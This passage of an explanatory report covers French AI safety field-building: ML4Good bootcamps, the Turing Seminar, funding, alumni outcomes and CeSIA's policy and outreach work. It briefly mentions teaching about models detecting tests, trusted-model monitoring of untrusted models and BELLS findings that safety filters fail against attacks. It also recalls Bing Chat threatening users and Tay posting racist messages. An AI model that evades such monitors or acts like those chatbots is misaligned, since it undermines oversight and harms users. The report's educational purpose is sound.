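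Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the textbook was still being written, wrote on Manifund that running the class was mostly a matter of following the guide for teachers. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use the second chapter at a bootcamp, had watched a talk based on it and was more critical. The talk mentioned a study in which language models had told students how to order a deadly pathogen, but not that errors in the plans would have made them fail. It also left out that experts had helped produce another alarming result. Acelas still wanted to use the material, but he didn't want it to be the only view of AI that participants heard.

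The authors admitted that keeping the book current is hard. For the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter, they built an AI tool that searches hundreds of papers, blog posts and podcast transcripts at once.

#### Who paid for it

Accounts of who paid for the Atlas differ. CeSIA wrote that Ryan Kidd had "mainly funded" it through Manifund, while the book's website credits only Open Philanthropy. In the 2025 request, the authors named both as funders of the first six months.

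Kidd, who helps to run the MATS research programme, had a budget from Manifund to distribute at his discretion. He explained on Manifund that he had given the minimum Grey needed to work on the book full-time, and that he thought Open Philanthropy was relatively unlikely to fund it. The simplest explanation is that Kidd paid first and Open Philanthropy joined later. None of the three accounts includes the amounts, so it is unclear from them who paid more.

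The authors then asked for between €47,000 and €183,000. The lower amount would fund one person for six months, and the higher amount would fund a year of work with professional translations, paid course leaders and at least nine videos. Chinese was their top priority for translation.

### Bootcamps outside France

While the university course stayed in Paris, ML4Good spread abroad. The group in Lausanne, which had run its own bootcamp in February 2023, planned another for September. EffiSciences helped Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner set up a bootcamp in Germany the same year. It offered organisers in other countries its teachers, programme, notebooks and practical advice, and had Italy and India in mind next. It wanted to go where people already cared about AI safety but nobody had the means to find the most promising ones.

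Camps followed in Britain and then in Brazil, where ML4Good worked with a local partner, the Condor Initiative, in July 2024. CeSIA counted the Brazilian camp as the ninth and said it created or revived four AI safety groups in Latin America. When ML4Good advertised its first Colombian camp, it was already inviting people to register their interest in camps in 2025. In spring 2025, ML4Good (2025) also listed Italy, but not India.

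*ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* (2024), a blog post by one of the trainees, describes one such camp, with 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook in a big, remote house. The participants ranged from students to people who had founded several companies.

ML4Good had no permanent staff for its first two years, and local groups or EffiSciences organised the camps one at a time. At the end of 2024 CeSIA announced that a separate organisation would take over, with Gardner as executive director and a target of ten camps a year. Carolina Oliveira later told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that she and Gardner were the only full-time employees in 2025. They planned 12 camps that year, so they hired teachers and assistants on contract. Some camps overlapped, which was difficult to organise. Oliveira also said it was hard to reach people who did not already know the AI safety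 world.

#### Costs and funders

Oliveira put the average cost of a camp at €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. The cheapest had cost €22,000 for eight days, and one with 26 people had cost about €40,000. Most of the money went on staff, and the next largest expense was the house. EffiSciences had reported a much lower figure, €900 a head, for its first two camps. That figure may have left out most of the teachers' pay, or volunteers may have done more of the work. Oliveira, who had not been at the early camps, believed they had probably cost more than later ones because nobody had yet set up a routine.

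At first Open Philanthropy paid for camps through local organisations. In 2023 it recommended €37,098 for the first German camp, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany*, and Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024) records €53,000 for the next one. If the whole €53,000 went to that camp, it cost more than €2,100 for each of the 25 trainees in 2024. Open Philanthropy also recommended £82,300 to Dandelion Labs for two British camps. The European Commission paid for some camps through Erasmus+, the EU programme for education and exchanges, though CeSIA did not say how much.

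Once the new organisation existed, the grants went directly to it. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) lists a grant of £114,504 from January 2025, and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists another of £709,496 over two years. The two total exactly £824,000, so the January payment may have been an advance on a single larger award.

The larger grant alone averages about £355,000 a year. At Oliveira's average cost, this would pay for 13 or 14 camps, more than ML4Good planned to run in 2025. Oliveira had "no complaints" about the funds available, but one foundation could end most of the programme by changing its priorities.

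### Professionals, and a course on governance

Each camp attracted 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. ML4Good initially selected participants using a written form, but by 2025 applicants were using language models to write their answers, which made the forms hard to assess. ML4Good added an interview of about 15 minutes for the best 40 or so applicants. Interviewers mostly wanted to know what applicants planned to do after the camp, and gave this more weight than technical background. Oliveira said that people, not AI, read all the applications.

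The organisers also asked applicants to commit to 10 to 20 hours of preparation. Preparation had been a weak point. *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*, a participant's account of the British camp of March 2024, had suggested choosing the preparatory tasks more carefully and getting more people to finish them, and the organisers had agreed.

ML4Good had begun with students and now also looked for people with jobs. Oliveira said this was because the board expected advanced AI to arrive soon and wanted people who could contribute without first going through several training programmes. Oliveira added that people with work experience were easier to place because many of the vacancies were not academic.

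ML4Good scheduled its first governance bootcamp in France for 17 to 27 July 2025 and accepted people without technical knowledge. It wanted applicants who might work on AI policy, for instance in a think tank, or who were good at connecting people. Ségerie returned to teach. About 40% of the programme came from the technical bootcamp, and the rest included the history of the EU AI Act, how different countries regulate AI, and workshops on explaining the subject to lawmakers and the public.

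### The 2026 camps

In 2026 ML4Good advertised eight-day camps in two tracks, one technical and one on governance and strategy. It advertised spring camps in Western Europe, Central Europe, Canada and South Africa. For late summer and autumn, ML4Good (2026) announced a technical camp in Britain, another in France, and two governance camps in France, the last of them from 19 to 27 October. Tuition, food and lodging are free, but participants normally pay for their own travel.

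ML4Good expected applicants to have taken a first step into the field, such as an online course or some serious reading. The original bootcamp had mainly aimed to get people started, but another programme had often done that for these applicants. ML4Good was trying to speed up their move into a job, a fellowship or a project.

A project manager from India, who lived in Germany and had no background in machine learning, attended a 2026 camp in Lyon and wrote about it online. The manager had found the camp on a careers website after reading books and listening to podcasts about AI risk, and wanted to know whether the arguments held up among people who had thought seriously about them. The other participants included lawyers, former consultants, policy researchers and people with strong technical backgrounds.

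The technical lessons explained how companies train a language model, first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally with rewards. The group also discussed how to tell whether a model detects that it is being tested, and how to use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one that may not be trustworthy. Nobody had to build a transformer. The participant thought people with a similar background would leave able to read research papers without panicking but would need much more training to do research.

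The teachers covered the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, American state laws, public opinion, and how soon very capable AI might arrive. The participant had expected everyone to agree that AI was dangerous and needed regulation. Instead, people disagreed about timelines, about which policies mattered, and about whether the field relied too much on one philosophical tradition. One evening the group watched a documentary and argued about it until after midnight, and on another they gave each other absurd slide presentations.

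Participants spent the last day and a half on a project of their choice. The one who wrote the account used the time to apply for fellowships and start drafting it, but left undecided about whether to work on AI governance full-time.

### How many camps, and how many French trainees

ML4Good and its founders have given totals at different times, but their accounts of individual camps are a better guide to each year.

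| Period | Camps | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to June 2023 | Two in France and one in Switzerland, according to Dana and colleagues | 36 in France |
| July to December 2023 | One in France and one in Germany, with another planned in Switzerland | No total |
| 2024 | At least four: two in Britain, one in Brazil and one in Germany | 25 in Germany |
| 2025 | 12 planned, according to Oliveira's interview with Gaspar | About 240, at 20 a camp |
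| 2026 | Four regions in the spring, then four camps in Europe, according to ML4Good | About 20 a camp |

At the end of 2024 CeSIA wrote that others had repeated the bootcamp "a dozen times worldwide". If ML4Good carried out its plan for 2025, the total had reached about two dozen by the start of 2026. In February 2026 AI-Phi still put the total at 15, probably copying the figure from an old biography.

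As the camps grew, their language and admissions changed. In mid-2023, Dana and colleagues recommended teaching in English and admitting people from other countries, and said the quality of the foreign applicants for their next camps had impressed them. This implies that the first two camps had mainly served people in France. All the 2026 camps are in English, and those in Europe are open to people from across the continent, so camps in France are no longer just for the French, as the project manager in Lyon shows.

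The announcements do not list the trainees' nationalities, but the French share must have fallen sharply, because ML4Good added camps on other continents and opened the ones in France to all of Europe. The number of French trainees may not have fallen. If about 240 people attended in 2025, French trainees would have needed only 15% of the places to match the 36 people who went to the first two camps. But French applicants were now competing with people from across Europe for about one place in seven.

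The change of language probably put off fewer people than the competition did, since most AI safety research is in English. The organisers wanted to reduce the risk from AI wherever the researchers lived, so it made sense to choose the best candidates from a larger pool. This was less obviously good for their other aim, a research field in France. The Turing Seminar, with about 100 students a year at two French schools and recorded lectures in French, probably now reaches far more people in France than the bootcamps do. But by the organisers' own account, it was much less successful than the bootcamps at getting students to work on AI safety.

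## Where the trained people went

The Turing Seminar and the bootcamps reached hundreds of students in France, but few students become researchers. The most detailed account of what these students did next is by Dana and colleagues, published in June 2023. It has six figures that are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 700 | Students the AI safety unit had reached |
| 43 | People "highly engaged" in AI safety |
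| 30 | Students, out of the 700, who were turning their careers towards AI safety research or field-building |
| 23 | Full-time equivalents, the working time of the 43 people added together |
| 16 | Trainees from the first two bootcamps, out of 36, who were highly involved |
| 7.4 | Counterfactual full-time equivalents from those two bootcamps |

### The count of June 2023

The 43 people included some of the unit's own team. Dana and colleagues listed founders and volunteers in their table of results, alongside the bootcamps and talks. They reported 16 highly involved people from the bootcamps, three from the hackathons, and up to seven from the Turing Seminar who wanted to learn more or to teach it. Those add up to at most 26, close to the 30 students, so most of the other 13 people were probably founders and volunteers.

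There is a case for including the founders in the results. According to his CV, Ségerie was the technical director of a start-up that built a search engine for scientific literature before he led the unit, and he might have stayed in industry if he had not helped to build EffiSciences. But the founders' time is also an input to the programmes, so counting it as a result would count the same hours twice. Including the founders also doesn't help a donor estimate how many researchers the next bootcamp will produce.

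Dana and colleagues used "highly engaged" to describe people who were convinced that the problem was real and were working on it in some way, for example by studying, writing blog posts, leading discussion groups, doing an internship or working on policy. The term would include a student teaching themselves in the evenings as well as someone with a research post.

The organisers added up time as well as people, so a student who spends half the week on AI safety counts as half a full-time equivalent. The 43 people came to 23 full-time equivalents, or slightly more than half-time each on average. A counterfactual figure should also leave out work that would have happened anyway. If a student works half-time on AI safety, and the organisers think there was a 40% chance that the student would have done so without them, the counterfactual figure is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 full-time equivalents.

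That calculation is only an illustration, because Dana and colleagues published their totals but not their judgement of each person. It is also unclear whether they made the second adjustment to the 23. They label the figures in their table as counterfactual, but in their explanation they describe the 23 simply as the time the 43 people spend working.

Dana and colleagues wrote that, on average, 3.7 new full-time people started working on AI safety after each bootcamp. Their definition supports only the weaker claim that each camp's trainees would together do as much work as 3.7 full-time people over "the coming months".

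The people who made these estimates had run the programmes, and several founders helped write the post, which ended with an appeal for funds. They knew many of the trainees personally, unlike an outside evaluator, but they also had reasons to make optimistic estimates. Nobody outside EffiSciences appears to have checked their judgements.

### The cost of a full-time equivalent

Dana and colleagues reported that the bootcamps cost about €900 per trainee and estimated that they produced 7.4 counterfactual full-time equivalents. For 36 trainees, the total was about €32,400, or about €4,400 per counterfactual full-time equivalent, excluding staff time. If the true effect was half the estimate, the cost per full-time equivalent rises to about €8,800.

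A more realistic cost would include the teachers' pay, as Oliveira's later average of €1,500 a head did. At that rate, the two camps would have cost €54,000.

| Cost per trainee | If the estimate of 7.4 is right | If it is twice too high |
|---|---|---|
| €900 | €4,400 | €8,800 |
| €1,500 | €7,300 | €14,600 |

Even €14,600 is less than a French doctoral student earns in a year, so the bootcamps look cheap on all of these assumptions, as long as the trainees kept going. If they stopped after six months, a full year of work would cost up to €29,200. The organisers could not know in June 2023 how long the trainees would last, but it was not encouraging that many former trainees in the Lovelace groups gave up within months.

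The table also leaves out the cost of running EffiSciences between camps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $205,000 for EffiSciences' work with students on AI safety, biological risks and climate change (*EffiSciences Existential Risk Programs*, 2023). Because some of that money paid for the other two subjects, the total cost per AI safety researcher can't be calculated.

### From thirty careers to hundreds

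The organisers' later claims are less detailed. In a 2024 funding request on Manifund, they wrote that they had reached more than 1,000 students and directed more than 30 people towards AI safety careers. The student figure had grown by almost half since June 2023, but the careers figure had hardly changed. They probably reused the old one, since the request refers donors to the LessWrong post for details.

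In his 2026 CV, Ségerie makes the much larger claim that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. About two dozen camps with 20 places each would have trained some 480 people by the start of 2026, and more than 40% of them would have to have changed career to reach even 200. The first two camps reached 44%, but only under the broad definition of "highly involved". The claim is more plausible if it includes students on the university courses and readers of the AI Safety Atlas, but Ségerie does not say how he counted.

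Biographies of Siméon Campos, another EffiSciences founder, also use the word "trained", but their claims are easier to believe. According to the OECD's *Siméon Campos*, his courses and programmes trained hundreds of people in France and the rest of Europe. Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos* gives a similar figure for French students trained by EffiSciences. The Turing Seminar alone could account for hundreds of trained students, most of whom did not go into AI safety.

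#### Lists of employers

ML4Good's advertisement for its spring 2026 camps said that its former trainees work at organisations including the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The advertisement for the summer camps (ML4Good, 2026) listed the Future of Life Institute instead of the Berkeley centre. Ségerie's CV adds Mistral, GPAI Policy Lab, Seldon Lab and LawZero, the non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. It also specifies the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

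None of the three lists includes a number, a name or a job title. They also cover trainees from every country, so an alumnus at the UK institute may well be British. Of the 11 employers, only CeSIA, SaferAI, GPAI Policy Lab and Mistral are French. EffiSciences' founders created or co-founded the first three. Mistral develops AI models, and Ségerie does not say whether the trainee there works on safety.

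#### Surveys

Other programmes have published more about their alumni. MATS surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes, between 2021 and 2023. Richards reported that 72 people (46%) replied, and that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship or independently. MATS also reported that three alumni were working to make AI more capable, correcting an earlier count of five.

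The survey's obvious weakness is that people with a good job in the field are more likely to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, warns that the replies came mostly from engaged and successful alumni. If none of the roughly 85 people who didn't answer worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%. Outsiders can at least do this calculation for MATS.

The results that ML4Good's organisers have published measure participants' satisfaction and don't show where they went afterwards. CeSIA wrote that participants rated their likelihood of recommending the bootcamp above 9 out of 10, and Ségerie's CV lists a 98% recommendation rate. People can recommend a free course without changing career. Oliveira told Gaspar that participants had to agree to complete surveys after the camp so that ML4Good could measure its impact, but she gave no results. She also said there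 was little follow-up beyond updates and occasional meetups at conferences.

#### Funders

Open Philanthropy has funded these programmes since January 2023, but its public grant notes give the amount and purpose, not what earlier trainees went on to do. Good Ventures' listing of the two-year award also leaves this out. In Manifund's *Biosecurity bootcamp by EffiSciences*, the person who approved money for the bootcamp on biological risks wrote only that the group "has a track record" in French AI safety field-building.

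Open Philanthropy's support grew over the years, which suggests that its staff thought well of the work. They may have seen private reports with better data. But they share the organisers' view of how urgent the problem is, so a renewed grant is weaker evidence than a published evaluation.

### The people with names

The careers of the people who ran the programmes are the easiest to follow. The table lists each person's main later role and the kind of work it involved.

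| Person | Link to the programmes | Later role | Kind of work | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie | Led EffiSciences' AI safety unit | Executive director of CeSIA | Policy and teaching, some research | Paris |
| Florent Berthet | Directed EffiSciences | Head of operations at CeSIA in 2024 | Field-building | Paris |
| Manuel Bimich | Worked with the AI safety unit from its early days | Head of strategy at CeSIA in 2024 | Policy and field-building | Paris |
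| Alexandre Variengien | Co-founded CeSIA | Head of research at CeSIA | Research | Paris |
| Diego Dorn | Head teacher at some ML4Good camps | Main contributor to CeSIA's BELLS project | Research and teaching | With CeSIA |
| Siméon Campos | Co-founded EffiSciences | Founder of SaferAI | Standards and policy, some research | France |
| Tom David | Helped to found EffiSciences | Head of GPAI Policy Lab | Policy | France |
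| Jonathan Claybrough | Worked in the AI safety unit | European Network for AI Safety | Field-building | Across Europe |

Variengien and Dorn are the clearest examples of technical researchers. Both worked on BELLS, which tests the filters that companies put around language models to catch dangerous requests. Variengien learned to do safety research outside EffiSciences, as an intern at Redwood Research in the United States and while writing his master's thesis at Conjecture, a safety company in London, before he co-founded CeSIA in France. He was also the second author of a well-known interpretability paper that traced how GPT-2 predicts which of two people's names should come next in a sentence.

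Campos sits on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI. SaferAI rates how well leading AI companies manage risk. Campos had also worked on large language models, according to his Foresight Institute biography.

Tom David's route was less typical. He had studied social sciences at ENS de Lyon and worked at the research centre of the national gendarmerie's officer school and for the chief of staff of the prefect of Yonne. The European Commission's *Tom David* calls his role in founding EffiSciences while a student "pivotal". According to Institut Montaigne's *Tom David*, he joined the think tank as a research assistant in February 2023 and became its policy officer for technological foresight. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*, he went on to run GPAI Policy Lab, which works on international cooperation to keep general-purpose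 AI under control, and was appointed as an expert to the EU's scientific panel on AI.

He also co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests AI models and studies their inner workings. EffiSciences can claim only part of the credit. PRISM Eval's chief executive, Nicolas Miailhe, had spent years in AI governance and led The Future Society, a think tank he co-founded in 2014, until December 2023, according to MATS's *Nico Miailhe*.

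Not everyone in CeSIA's wider circle is a former student. Fabien Roger of Anthropic advises CeSIA, but CeSIA doesn't describe him as a former trainee. Milo Rignell, a board member, wrote about AI safety for Institut Montaigne before moving to the French AI company LightOn.

The published accounts describe all eight people in the table as founders, staff or teachers, and name no French student who first heard of AI safety from EffiSciences and now has a research post in France. There may well be several who go unnamed, since most people in their twenties have no official biography and an organisation should not publish its students' jobs without their permission. ML4Good could still publish how many there are without naming them.

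### Internships and doctorates

In June 2023 Dana and colleagues blamed the shortage of first internships when they wrote that "the existing pipelines are clogged".

A French master's student in machine learning normally finishes the degree with a research internship of several months. The internship supervisor often becomes the student's doctoral supervisor or recommends the student to someone else. If France has no safety internships, a Turing Seminar student who wants to stay in the country will choose another subject in the spring of the final year and may keep it for a decade.

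A doctorate is harder to arrange than an internship. Non-profits can pay interns but can't award doctorates, and a doctoral student needs about three years of pay and an experienced academic accredited to supervise. France had few senior academics in AI safety because it had trained few doctoral students in the subject, and it would keep training few until it had more supervisors.

EffiSciences wanted to solve both problems. It planned internships and a laboratory, and it hoped to persuade public institutions to create research posts and funders to pay for projects.

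#### Some relief, mostly outside the universities

A year later Berthet was more positive, writing in the comments on the 2024 request that the pipeline "is now working well". But he was explaining why CeSIA could take on several missions at once, and the benefit he mentioned was that field-building helped it recruit volunteers. He did not say how many students had found internships.

The same request included $50,000 for research grants and internships. The organisers had already raised $150,000 but had set it aside for the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's salary, so the internships still needed a donor. When CeSIA introduced itself at the end of 2024, its list of activities did not include a university laboratory.

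France did gain employers in CeSIA, SaferAI, GPAI Policy Lab and PRISM Eval, which offered work that would have been hard to find in Paris in 2022. But they were small. CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers at the end of 2024, and Ségerie's 2026 CV describes a team of seven. Most of their work was in policy, standards or testing, so a student who wanted to spend several years on the theory of interpretability, for example, would still have needed a university or a company laboratory.

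The best sign of progress on doctorates was the involvement of Vincent Corruble, the Sorbonne professor who advised the Atlas team and became CeSIA's scientific director. He regularly visited the Berkeley centre and worked with Ségerie and the others on BELLS. But one professor can help only a few of the hundred students who take the Turing Seminar each year.

In September 2024, IRT SystemX, an established French technology institute, began a training programme in a related field, trustworthy AI. According to the institute's *Training the future experts of trustworthy AI*, the first 12 participants were young graduates and professionals, many of whom were already putting AI into industrial systems. They would learn to make these systems reliable and explainable, which overlaps with the Turing Seminar, but the programme did not offer research posts on loss of control.

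Job prospects improved much more abroad. BlueDot Impact wrote that its graduates now had far more opportunities than in 2022. GovAI, a research organisation based in Britain, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 in 2025 and took in 11 new research scholars. French students with good English could apply for many of these openings. This eased the shortage for them, but it may have made it harder for France to build its own research field.

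Even abroad, some people do not go straight from training into a job. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people who took part in nine fellowships, which are supposed to lead directly to jobs. More than 10% of these people did another fellowship afterwards.

### People who would have come anyway

BlueDot Impact's study of its own 2022 online course is the most useful comparison, because its staff tried to work out who would have entered the field without the course, using graduates' career plans from 2022 and their answers to a 2024 survey. The number of participants working more or less full-time on AI safety rose from 18 at the start of the course to 123 two years later, about 37% of the group.

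BlueDot Impact claimed credit for 20 of the 105 newcomers. It believed that the other 85 would have worked on AI safety anyway, and that the course had helped them find better opportunities or do the work better. This is also a self-assessment, but a much more cautious one.

If the same share applied to the first two French bootcamps, about three of the 16 highly involved trainees would owe their involvement to the camp, and not all three would be working full-time. Dana and colleagues' estimate of 7.4 full-time equivalents is therefore quite possibly double the true figure.

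The French share may have been higher, though. People who sign up for an online course on AI alignment are already interested in the subject. The Turing Seminar reached students who might only have wanted an interesting option in their master's programme, and who could not take a similar course elsewhere in France. The course is more likely to have made the difference for them.

ML4Good's later trainees resemble BlueDot Impact's much more closely, because its interviewers favour applicants who already plan to work on AI safety. This makes sense if the aim is to recruit future colleagues, but it also means that many of those who succeed would probably have succeeded anyway. One trainee at a British camp in September 2024 had followed AI safety as a hobby for about two years and had already taken BlueDot Impact's course (*ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report*). If this trainee later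 gets a job in the field, both organisations could count it as a success, and so could MATS if the trainee went there in between.

Some of the founders were also interested in AI safety before EffiSciences existed. According to Tom David's Oxford biography, he had worked on the security of general-purpose AI since GPT-2, which came out more than two years before EffiSciences began.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the period that Dana and colleagues counted. In June 2023 they wrote that public debate had opened up to the risks of AI and that the French press regularly covered them. Some of their students would have become interested that winter even if no one from EffiSciences had visited their school. The same attention brought money and jobs to the field worldwide, which by 2026 had made it easier for any trained person to find a place in it.

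The organisers may have understated their impact in some respects. They noted that the 2023 figures left out the camps they had helped others run, such as the one in Switzerland. Helping someone enter the field two years earlier also has value, especially if advanced AI arrives as soon as the organisers fear. The counts also excluded the value of the organisations the founders later created.

ML4Good's interviews now make it possible to compare trainees with applicants who narrowly missed a place, about 20 per camp. ML4Good could ask both groups what they were doing two years after the camp.

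Until someone does this, only a rough estimate is possible for France. If BlueDot Impact's proportions apply, the first two camps might account for three people. In the first year of the Turing Seminar, five of the 40 students wanted to learn more. At that rate, the roughly 300 students over the next three years would have included nearly 40 interested people. A fifth of them, or seven or eight, might not have found the subject otherwise. That makes about ten French people in total. Fewer than ten will be researchers, since some will have chosen policy or teaching, or given up. The total could be two or three times as high if EffiSciences' more generous view of its own influence is right. French trainees from the later camps would add to it, but ML4Good has not published how many there were.

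## The founding of CeSIA and its turn to the public, 2024 to 2026

EffiSciences' AI safety unit had spent two years teaching students. In spring 2024 its leaders set up CeSIA, which took over the courses and also tried to reach officials, journalists and the general public.

CeSIA gave March 2024 as its start date in its launch announcement but May in its funding request on Manifund. Perhaps the team began work in March and adopted the name publicly in May.

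At first CeSIA was legally part of EffiSciences. When Nathan Metzger complained on Manifund that he had been unable to donate through the request, Berthet told him to donate to EffiSciences and leave his name so that the money could go to CeSIA. This arrangement would last until the team registered a separate non-profit. Berthet was still running EffiSciences at the time, while also working as CeSIA's head of operations under Ségerie.

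### Money and staff

On Manifund, the team set out a budget for its first 12 months.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries for six full-time equivalents | $212,000 |
| Research grants and internships | $50,000 |
| Talks, round tables and workshops | $24,000 |
| Offices, equipment, travel, subscriptions and computing | $52,000 |
| Total | $338,000 |

The salaries come to about $35,000 per full-time post, probably much less than the same people could have earned in a company lab in Paris. The team named recruitment among the most likely causes of failure. It wanted policy staff who knew AI safety well and had good contacts in government, and it found such people rare. It had already raised $150,000 and still needed $188,000.

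By the end of 2024, CeSIA's larger funders included Effektiv Spenden, a German group that passes donations on to charities; Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; and a new Swedish foundation that CeSIA did not name. Some grants were for particular projects, and CeSIA could spend the rest as it liked. It did not publish the amounts. None of these funders is French, although CeSIA's first audience was French officials and citizens.

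CeSIA's staff at that time was larger than budgeted, but had fallen to seven by the time of Ségerie's 2026 CV. *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026) advertises three more CeSIA positions, with applications due by 22 May 2026. One hire would lead policy analysis, one would lead communications, and one would assist the directors. The communications and operations hires had to be fluent in French, but the head of policy analysis did not.

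### Why CeSIA wanted the public's attention

CeSIA wrote in its announcement that "technical AI safety alone is not enough." It expected poor understanding of the risks among officials and citizens to hold back any solution researchers found.

CeSIA called AI safety "a coordination problem" at its root, and believed that "most of the population" knew nothing of the catastrophic risks. Suppose a laboratory invents a reliable test for dangerous behaviour that delays each new model by three months. A company that adopts the test alone falls three months behind its rivals. All the companies might accept the delay if a law imposed it on everyone, but parliament will pass such a law only if enough members understand what the test is for.

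CeSIA wanted to reach the public partly because public opinion influences politicians. Ministers read the news and hear the worries of their families and colleagues, so an informed public can put a subject on the political agenda when an expert's memo would fail to.

France seemed a good place to try this. It would host a global AI summit in February 2025, and several leading AI companies had laboratories there. It also strongly supported open models, which CeSIA worried would let many more people misuse future AI and make it harder to control. CeSIA also worried that a system might one day copy itself from computer to computer without help.

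The turn to the public changed CeSIA's method as well as its audience, since EffiSciences had found one-to-one contact more effective than talks. Large audiences make more sense for CeSIA's new purpose, because citizens can support stricter rules without changing careers. But citizens who worry about AI may not want the rules that CeSIA wants. They may care more about their jobs or their children's phones, and politicians can respond to those concerns without addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

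CeSIA said it would look for actions that nobody else was likely to take, and promised articles on how it estimated the effect of its projects. Public outreach is the hardest of its activities to assess this way, because the press was already covering AI risk and some of the public interest would have arisen without CeSIA.

### Too many jobs for a small team

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented on the Manifund request that advocacy, research and field-building seemed "very different things for such a small and new org", and asked how worried the team was about being spread too thin.

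Berthet agreed this was a good point and said they might have to narrow their work later, but he first wanted to try several approaches and see which worked. He thought all three mattered if France was to take safety more seriously, and that each helped the others. Teaching brought in volunteers, of whom CeSIA had more than 15, and research gave it access to public institutions that wanted its tools and expertise.

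The details he gave supported Nanda's concern, since two of CeSIA's three main activities had barely started or depended on a few specialists. For public awareness, it had one employee working about half-time and three or four volunteers. It had begun talking to a few institutions about technical projects, but it had not yet done any policy advocacy and was still looking for someone to do it.

The specialists did the research. Their main project, BELLS, found that each safety filter it tested performed badly on at least one kind of attack. CeSIA also looked into "constructability", the idea of building a very capable AI from ordinary code that people can read, instead of training a neural network.

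CeSIA wrote that technical work could create "new narratives" to use when discussing AI risks, which is an unusual reason for doing research. The message from its work on filters was that safeguards "are full of holes". The danger is that researchers who need a message may publish only the tests that support it. The team at least presented the work at a research workshop, where other specialists could examine it.

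Two years later, CeSIA had narrowed its work roughly as Berthet had said it might. ML4Good took over the bootcamps. CeSIA kept the Turing Seminar and the AI Safety Atlas, which Ségerie says had reached more than 1,000 students by 2026. It also continued some research. Ségerie lists a 2025 paper on detecting misuse, written with Mariaccia and Dorn, but nothing on constructability after 2024. His other 2025 papers reviewed the field or dealt with international cooperation.

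He now divides the team's work into three policy areas: France, Europe and international agreements. CeSIA advertised no research jobs in May 2026. The "several approaches" had narrowed mainly to policy, along with a course and a textbook.

### A comparison with the banks

In the job advertisement, CeSIA (2026) said it aimed to build, over the next 18 months, what governments need to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. It wanted precise risk thresholds, tests that do not depend on a company's goodwill, legally required disclosure, and international coordination, so that no company would have to choose "between caution and survival".

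CeSIA based its argument on the 2008 financial crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that recent financial innovations had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later, large banks collapsed. CeSIA listed the faults that had been visible beforehand. Banks used their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed, and supervisors in a voluntary programme could inspect the books but not order changes. Credit rating agencies took payment from the firms whose products they graded.

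The comparison is most useful for describing incentives. AI companies also design many of the tests for their own models, and if they fail, outsiders bear much of the harm. The comparison is less useful as a forecast, because Rajan is famous for having been right and people rarely retell warnings that proved wrong. The crisis also doesn't show which AI rules would work, since banks already had binding rules in 2005, some of them badly designed.

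### Newspapers, television and a newsletter

CeSIA's first notable public work was an op-ed backed by Bengio, which had appeared in a major French newspaper by the time of the Manifund request. CeSIA's English version was titled "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". CeSIA built on the same idea in the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025.

Later in 2024 Ségerie gave Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French trade publication for engineers, three examples of what AI must never be able to do: carry out cyberattacks entirely on its own, significantly raise the risk of pandemics, or copy itself. He approved of the policies under which several large companies test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back those that are too risky, but these policies were voluntary and he wanted the law to require them. The 2026 advertisement has essentially the same goal.

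CeSIA wrote that it generally showed people failures that had already happened and avoided "theoretical stuff like the orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. Ségerie took this approach when he explained alignment in the interview. He described Microsoft's Bing Chat, which insulted and threatened users, and Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynist messages on Twitter.

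His example for biological weapons was less apt. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 38 laboratories to make a sequence from the Spanish flu virus, and 36 had done so. That is a serious weakness, and a more capable AI might help someone exploit it. But the experiment tested the laboratories' checks and did not measure how much AI helps.

According to his CV, Ségerie has since appeared on TF1, France's main television channel, and France Inter, its main public radio station. *Le Monde* and the business daily *Les Échos* have featured or cited CeSIA. The CV doesn't show how often this happened, or whether the journalists were covering CeSIA's own work or seeking comment on someone else's.

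CeSIA also publishes a free newsletter on AI. Issues typically cover new AI capabilities, recent incidents and research, competition between companies and countries, and new laws. The editors also take positions. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simpler rules?"), they wrote that the European Commission was loosening its AI rules "under cover" of administrative simplification and making companies the judges of their own systems. *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seat belts"), from summer 2026, includes news of a declaration in Rome by Nobel laureates, former heads of state and religious leaders who wanted the world to be able to slow the most advanced AI.

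### Nine YouTubers and three million views

CeSIA reached its largest audience through French YouTubers. By the end of 2024 it had worked with nine of them, advising some and giving interviews to others. One of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month.

CeSIA wrote that, since half of French people watch YouTube, the video had reached almost 10% of the country's YouTube users, perhaps a larger share than any AI safety video had reached in any other language. Half of France's roughly 68 million people is 34 million, and three million is just under 9% of that.

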